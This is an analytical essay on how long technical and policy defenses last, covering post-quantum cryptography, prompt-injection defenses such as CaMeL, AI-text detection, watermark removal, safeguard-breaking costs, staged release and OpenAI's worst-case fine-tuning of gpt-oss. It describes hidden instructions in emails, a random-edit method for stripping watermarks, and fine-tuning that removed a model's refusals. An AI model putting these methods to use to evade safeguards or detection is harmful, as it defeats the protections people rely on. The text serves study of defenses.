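*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions to a warning that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on December 2. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from its wording that common 256-bit elliptic-curve methods are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might be usable for a while. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Valsorda's conclusion is an educated guess, and Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than naming the broken methods.

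Even without these details, the announcement shows why decades of survival don't guarantee that a computational defense will hold. A larger key adds predictable protection against faster computers, but nobody can predict when someone will find a better algorithm. If the weaknesses have always existed, the old estimates of how much computation an attack needs were wrong from the start.

The recommended replacements are post-quantum methods, designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. They rely on different mathematics, and the companies say that the new weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. But a few days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on the kind of problem that two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on. These problems involve grids of points called lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant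 encryption* that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards' mathematics over the long run.

A group of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the key sizes people use, the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computing than earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. It matters because the computing it needs grows more slowly with the size of the key. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps for a key of size n and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). When n is 1,024, the old attack takes about 2^307 steps and the new one 2^1,000. When n is about a million, the old attack takes about 2^315,000 and the new one about 2^8,000. The new attack is useless against the small key, but it means that making keys longer adds less security than people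 had believed.

CIRG expects the attack to improve and still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods much more easily. It also suggests encrypting with two methods based on different mathematics, so an attacker must break both. If each method independently had a 10 percent chance of failing within 20 years, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the same advance in AI mathematics broke both.

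### Messages recorded today

An encrypted message that an eavesdropper has saved is in the same position as a scraped portrait. The NSA warns, in an advisory Tsai quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Switching to better encryption in 2027 protects messages sent from then on, but not the saved copies. A secret that has to last until 2050 therefore needs encryption today that will still hold then.

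Forward secrecy protects old messages if the server's permanent key is stolen later, but not if someone solves the mathematical problem that the key exchange relies on. Two computers create a new temporary key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so someone who steals the permanent key in 2030 still can't read a conversation from 2026. In the most common method, one computer picks a secret number a and sends g^a, the other picks b and sends g^b, and both can then calculate the shared key g^(ab). (The arithmetic uses remainders or points on a curve, which makes it hard to get a from g^a.) Both computers delete a and b, but an eavesdropper who recorded g^a and g^b can reconstruct the key if somebody later finds a fast way to calculate a from g^a.

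Digital signatures hold up better over time. If a signature proved a website's identity during a visit in 2026, a forgery in 2030 can't change what happened during that visit. But forgery is a danger for devices and documents that still rely on the old kind of signature in 2030. For example, an attacker could forge the signature on a software update for a machine whose owner can't replace its built-in key.

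### Proofs and their limits

A proof can rule out whole classes of attack, including those nobody has invented. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a result for image classifiers. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If a share p of the noisy copies get that label, with p above one half, no change to the picture smaller than

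R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, R is 0.64. The method can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. But it doesn't depend on how an attacker finds the change, so a more capable attacker has no advantage inside the limit.

The guarantee covers only small changes, however. On ImageNet, their classifier gave the right answer with a guaranteed R of at least 0.5 for 49 percent of pictures. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, which range from 0 to 1. A typical input has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values. Brightening every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, is a change of size 1.52 and falls outside the guarantee. The classifier may well handle the brighter picture correctly,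 but the proof doesn't cover it. The certificate for unlearnable pictures has the same kind of limit.

Proofs about what an AI agent may do can cover much more. The developer can restrict what the agent is authorized to do after it reads untrusted text, as Progent does, even if nobody can recognize every hidden instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the emails or web pages but can't act. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that breaks the developer's rules. A hidden instruction in an email can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without reading the email. The email might still supply a false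 address, so the rules have to specify which sources may provide one. On a standard benchmark, the protected agent completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) extends the idea to every source the model reads. The system ranks sources by trust, with the operator's instructions first, then the user, stored documents and the web. Anything computed from several sources gets the rank of the least trusted one. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. Because there are only a few ranks, Shkolnikov could check the possible combinations by computer. None of the 8,729 configurations let an untrusted source change the task or authorize an action, and a further argument extends the result to longer chains of inputs.

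This check doesn't involve the language model, so the result holds however capable the model or the attacker becomes. It would hold even if the model's supplier had secretly trained it to cooperate with attackers.

The same system also tries to keep hidden instructions from affecting the model's written answers, but no proof covers this protection. A cleaning step and a set of warnings raised the share of attacks resisted from 27 to 94 percent. When attackers adapted to the defense, the figure fell to 87 percent, with a wide margin of error because there were only 30 scenarios per type of attack. In one failure, the model was asked to summarize the relationship between two characters but wrote a haiku instead. None of the 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorized action succeeded.

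The proof assumes that the operator labels every source correctly and that nobody has compromised the software that checks and carries out actions. A more capable attacker could look for a bug in that software. It could also plant false claims in an answer to persuade the user, who does have the authority to act. These restrictions also make an agent less useful, because people sometimes want it to follow instructions in an email.

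### Detecting text written by AI

Some defenses weaken just because models improve at their ordinary work. For example, a program that detects AI-written text relies on differences between AI and human writing, and language models learn by imitating human writing.

Let TV be the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that any single rule flags. A detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can therefore catch at most x + TV of AI texts, and never more than all of them. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve of texts caught against false alarms, so

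AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min( 1, x + TV ) dx = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text limits how well any detector can tell them apart. When that distance is 0.2, no detector can achieve an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.68, however much computing it uses.

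Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine more than one text. A slight difference that proves little about one post may be obvious across a few hundred posts from the same account. For n independent texts, the combined distance is at least 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2) by a standard inequality, so the best detector scores at least halfway between that distance and 1. The table shows what this implies.

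| Distance TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC with one text | Number of texts sufficient for an AUROC of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 192 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 779 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | about 19,600 |

Pooling many texts works well for detecting a network of fake accounts that posts every day, but it doesn't help a teacher with a single essay. The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent and come from the same source, and that the detector knows how human and AI writing differ. If the total variation distance between the two shrinks to a tenth, the detector needs about a hundred times as many texts, so better imitation can still defeat it in practice.

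More capable models may not imitate people better. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, which gives the models a recognizable style that most people don't share. A newer model might therefore be easier to detect by default. But a more capable model can also write like a particular person when instructed to, and someone trying to avoid detection will give it that instruction.

### Can a watermark restore the difference?

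A developer can make AI text different from human text by adding a watermark. For example, the model may slightly favor certain words according to a secret key, so that anyone with the key can detect the pattern. This difference doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses.

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues prove that a strong watermark is impossible under two assumptions. By "strong" they mean that no attacker with limited computing can remove the mark without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. Their assumptions concern what the attacker can do:

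- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve the quality, and enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other.

To remove a watermark, the attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. The detector can flag only a tiny share of those, or it would constantly flag text by people who had not used the model. So the final text is very likely to pass as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which kind of watermark the developer used.

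More capable models make it easier to satisfy the assumption that an attacker can judge quality, because the attacker can have a model compare two versions. Judging an answer is also often easier than writing it, so the attacker's model can be weaker than the one that produced the marked text.

The assumption about small changes is more open to doubt. Good answers to a difficult request may differ so much that small edits can't turn one into another without spoiling the text along the way, in which case the proof would not apply. If a request has only a few good answers, the attacker has little room to change the text, but hiding a watermark in it is also hard for the developer. The attack can also take many steps, which may not be worth it for someone who wants to disguise thousands of texts. A watermark can therefore still catch people who copy a model's answer unchanged or edit it lightly.

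## How long can a defense last, and how can the defender move again?

Unless a fixed defense relies on a proof or on information the attacker lacks, it only increases the effort an attack takes, and that effort falls over time. The defender therefore needs to know roughly how long the defense will last and what they can still do when it fails.

### The most an attacker has to pay

Suppose a company publishes a language model with safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. An attacker who wants this help can break the safeguards or train another model without any. However strong the safeguards are, the attacker never has to spend more than the cost of training the other model, and that cost keeps falling.

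Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

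Let C be the present cost of obtaining the capability afresh, B the attacker's budget, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. The attacker can afford it at the time T when C/g^T = B, which gives

T = ln( C/B ) / ln( g ).

Suppose C is $1 million and B is $10,000. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With g = 6, the protection lasts ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years.

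If a defense costs less to break than the ceiling, the formula still works with C replaced by the cost of breaking the defense, provided that cost falls at the same rate. Making the defense ten times as expensive to break then adds ln(10)/ln(6) years, or about 1.3 years. Once breaking it costs more than training a new model, strengthening it further adds no time.

A defense's lifetime depends heavily on g, which nobody knows precisely. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, Ho and colleagues had to estimate how much capability increases with computation. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Two implied yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, and the third implied twentyfold. The full range of estimates is from 1 (no gain) to 50.

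An older estimate is much lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation in 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

| Assumed source of the falling cost | Yearly factor g | Lifetime if C is 100 times B | Time added by a tenfold stronger defense |
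|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, at the rate Hernandez and Brown found | 1.7 | 8.9 years | 4.4 years |
| Algorithms, central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| The same, with chips doubling in value for money every two years | 8.5 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Algorithms, highest estimate of Ho and colleagues | 50 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |

### What the formula leaves out

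The ceiling drops to almost nothing if another developer publishes an equally capable model, because the attacker can then download it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a public proprietary model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Several other leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

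The gap in cyber skills seems to be slightly longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer open-weight model in October 2026.

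So within a year, anyone may be able to download a model with an ability that only hosted models have today, and 2.6 years looks too long. But these gaps are averages over many test questions, and a dangerous ability could spread faster or slower than the average. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026.

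Most current safeguards fail long before the ceiling matters. For example, Maiwald and colleagues undid the filtering of their largest protein model for less than $100. If breaking a defense costs $100 and the attacker has $10,000, the formula gives a negative lifetime, which means the defense had already failed on the day of release.

The formula also assumes that costs fall smoothly, but a new technique can suddenly make an expensive attack cheap. Someone who trains a model from scratch also needs data and skilled engineers, which raises the total cost above that of computing alone. But Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves out models distilled from stronger ones, which may cost an attacker much less.

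### When is a temporary defense enough?

A short-lived defense can be enough for information that soon loses its value. A company's quarterly results need protection only until the company publishes them. The Glaze team makes a similar case for protecting artwork temporarily. But a recipe for a weapon stays sensitive much longer.

Delay can also give other people time to prepare. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. During that time, software makers could use the leading models to find and fix weaknesses in their products, power companies could improve their security, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these only as examples and leaves the actual list to experts.

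Toner's argument depends on the falling cost of a fixed capability. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to permanently stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year. She still supports modest delays and wants companies to detect dangerous capabilities earlier, since both lengthen the buffer.

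Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptation can still help after a model's safeguards have failed. For example, a laboratory can screen orders for synthetic DNA without knowing which model the customer used. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build this kind of resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

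Defenders may also have better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that the efficiency gains that let small groups reach an old capability also let the largest developers reach new ones. Those developers could then use their lead to build defenses, if defense is possible. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model wouldn't be enough to stop them.

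Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computer systems can't finish in a gap of four to seven months.

A temporary defense can also be enough if it lasts until its replacement is ready, as with a filter that a hosting company will soon update.

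### Keeping control of the original

A company has the most options after a defense fails if it hosts the model itself, but none of those options work on a stolen copy. This is one reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers stolen weights as well as misuse of the company's products. Even without a theft, other developers may have trained their own models on the hosted model's answers.

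### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a model to a few users first and to everyone later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes a version in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. This gives them a head start only if they put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a comparable model elsewhere.

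Suppose defenders finish at a random time, at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. If the public release comes after τ years, the chance that defenders finish first is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × ( 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ) ).

Commey's baseline λ is 0.95, so attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. The table uses this value with assumed times for the defenders.

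| Defenders' average time to finish | Wait before public release | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |

In this example, working twice as fast helps more than waiting twice as long. Even waiting forever would raise the first figure only to 68 percent, because attackers keep looking for substitutes. The model treats all the defenders' work as a single task and leaves out the possibility that a selected user leaks the weights. After the public release, the developer can't return to an earlier stage.

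Holding a model back can also delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency or a criminal group may be able to steal the model, distill it or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have no alternative. Under Commey's baseline rates, sophisticated attackers have an 85 percent chance of having a substitute after two years, compared with 75 percent for defenders. Releasing the model would then help defenders more, if both groups find it equally useful.

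But release helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have no other way to get such a model. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to immediate release with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The rates are also assumed, not measured, so the analysis is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

### Models that keep changing

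Goodfellow (2019) argues in *A Research Agenda* that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it forever. Suppose a classifier gets 2 percent of ordinary inputs wrong. An attacker who sends ordinary inputs will find a mistake after about 50 attempts on average. If the attacker then repeats that input for the rest of 10,000 attempts, the classifier will be wrong about 99.5 percent of the time.

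Randomizing the model's answers doesn't solve the problem, since the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time. Goodfellow therefore suggests that models should keep changing while in use. In his simplest example, the model stores every input and does not classify the same input twice. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the error rate is no higher than the original 2 percent.

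He presents this as a toy example. Attackers could make small changes to the repeated input, and honest users sometimes send identical inputs, as when two people ask a spam filter about the same email.

The defense fails if the attacker has a copy of the model. The attacker can then privately collect 10,000 different inputs that the model gets wrong and send each one once, and the model will get every one wrong. Goodfellow hopes that a more sophisticated model could change so unpredictably that a stolen copy would soon be out of date. That might protect the running service, but it wouldn't help against someone who wants to use the copy itself, for instance to write malicious software.

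### Protecting things again

New protection can't cover old copies, so it is most useful when the new material differs from the old. A painter who has just changed her style can protect it from the start if no unprotected examples are online yet. A developer who publishes a new version of a model with stronger safeguards mainly helps honest users who want a safer model.

### Laws that bind the second mover

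Unlike any perturbation, a law can forbid a company from using portraits it has already scraped or require the company to delete them, whatever recognition model the company has. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues recommended legislation rather than better cloaking tools. Lawmakers can also amend a law when attackers find a way around it.

Enforcement depends on finding whoever holds the copy. A face-recognition company has customers, an address and money to lose, but a stalker with copies on a hard disk may never be noticed. Even a company that obeys an order to delete its archive can't delete copies it has already sold.

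Dangerous AI capabilities are harder to control by law than scraped portraits, because more people could obtain them as costs fall. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares the problem with controlling nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights.

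Many AI laws bind the first mover instead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, AI companies' own safety frameworks helped form the basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such laws can influence what a developer releases but have little effect on someone who has already downloaded a model.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test was meant to determine whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to a "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

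In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. But the attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and gave it data on laboratory work, including procedures with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

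The biology training substantially raised the model's scores, partly because it no longer refused. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it still did worse than the company's o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below "High". On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

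This was a much harder test than asking the unmodified model harmful questions, but Wallace and colleagues say they may still have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not retrain the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. Needing that many attempts would probably discourage someone trying to attack a live network unnoticed, but perhaps not someone privately searching public code for weaknesses.

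The test used the best training methods OpenAI had in 2025, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses better methods in 2028. If the cost of fine-tuning also falls sixfold a year, fine-tuning that cost $3 million in 2025 will cost about $14,000 in 2028. The assumption that the attacker can't train such a model from scratch may not last either. If training one cost $18 million in 2025, an attacker with $3 million could afford it a year later at the same rate of decline.

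A wealthy attacker in 2028 will probably prefer a newer open-weight model, though, so gpt-oss may add very little to the danger by then. Alternatives limit the harm that one release can add, just as they limit how long one defense can last. But judging each release only by the danger it adds could let the total danger keep growing, because each new model may pass the test by being only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

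### Margins and expiry dates

A developer can allow for later progress by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required a "scaling buffer", meaning that tests had to give a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective computation of the dangerous level. Effective computation counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It relied on observations and rough predictions, and judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly.

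How long such a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. The current policy gives a ninefold increase in effective computation as an example of a normal year, and an 81-fold increase as an example of a year in which progress doubles. A sixfold margin would last about ten months at the first rate and five at the second. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the time between its tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, so at the doubled pace a model could use up the whole margin between two tests.

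Anthropic's current policy relies more on regular updates. The company plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as they are now, but says it can't give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". It publishes risk reports that describe how safe its models are at the time. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, asks developers to recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

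In its policy, Anthropic assumes different attackers for different dangers. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals and small teams with basic technical training, and for new ones, teams with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. If AI systems can automate much of AI research, Anthropic's recommendations also cover attackers backed by leading states. These descriptions go out of date, because a small team may later be able to do what only a well-funded one can do now.

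A developer could attach an expiry date to a safety claim. Suppose a safeguard has to stop attackers who can spend $10,000, and testers find that breaking it costs $60,000. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the claim holds for one year at most, and less time if somebody publishes a new kind of attack. The developer would have to repeat the tests before then or withdraw the claim.

A developer whose safety claim expires can strengthen a hosted model's safeguards or take the model offline. Before releasing an open-weight model, it would have to show that the model will remain safe for as long as people might use it. OpenAI can repeat its worst-case test on gpt-oss with newer methods, but a bad result could serve only as a warning, because the company can't recall copies already downloaded.
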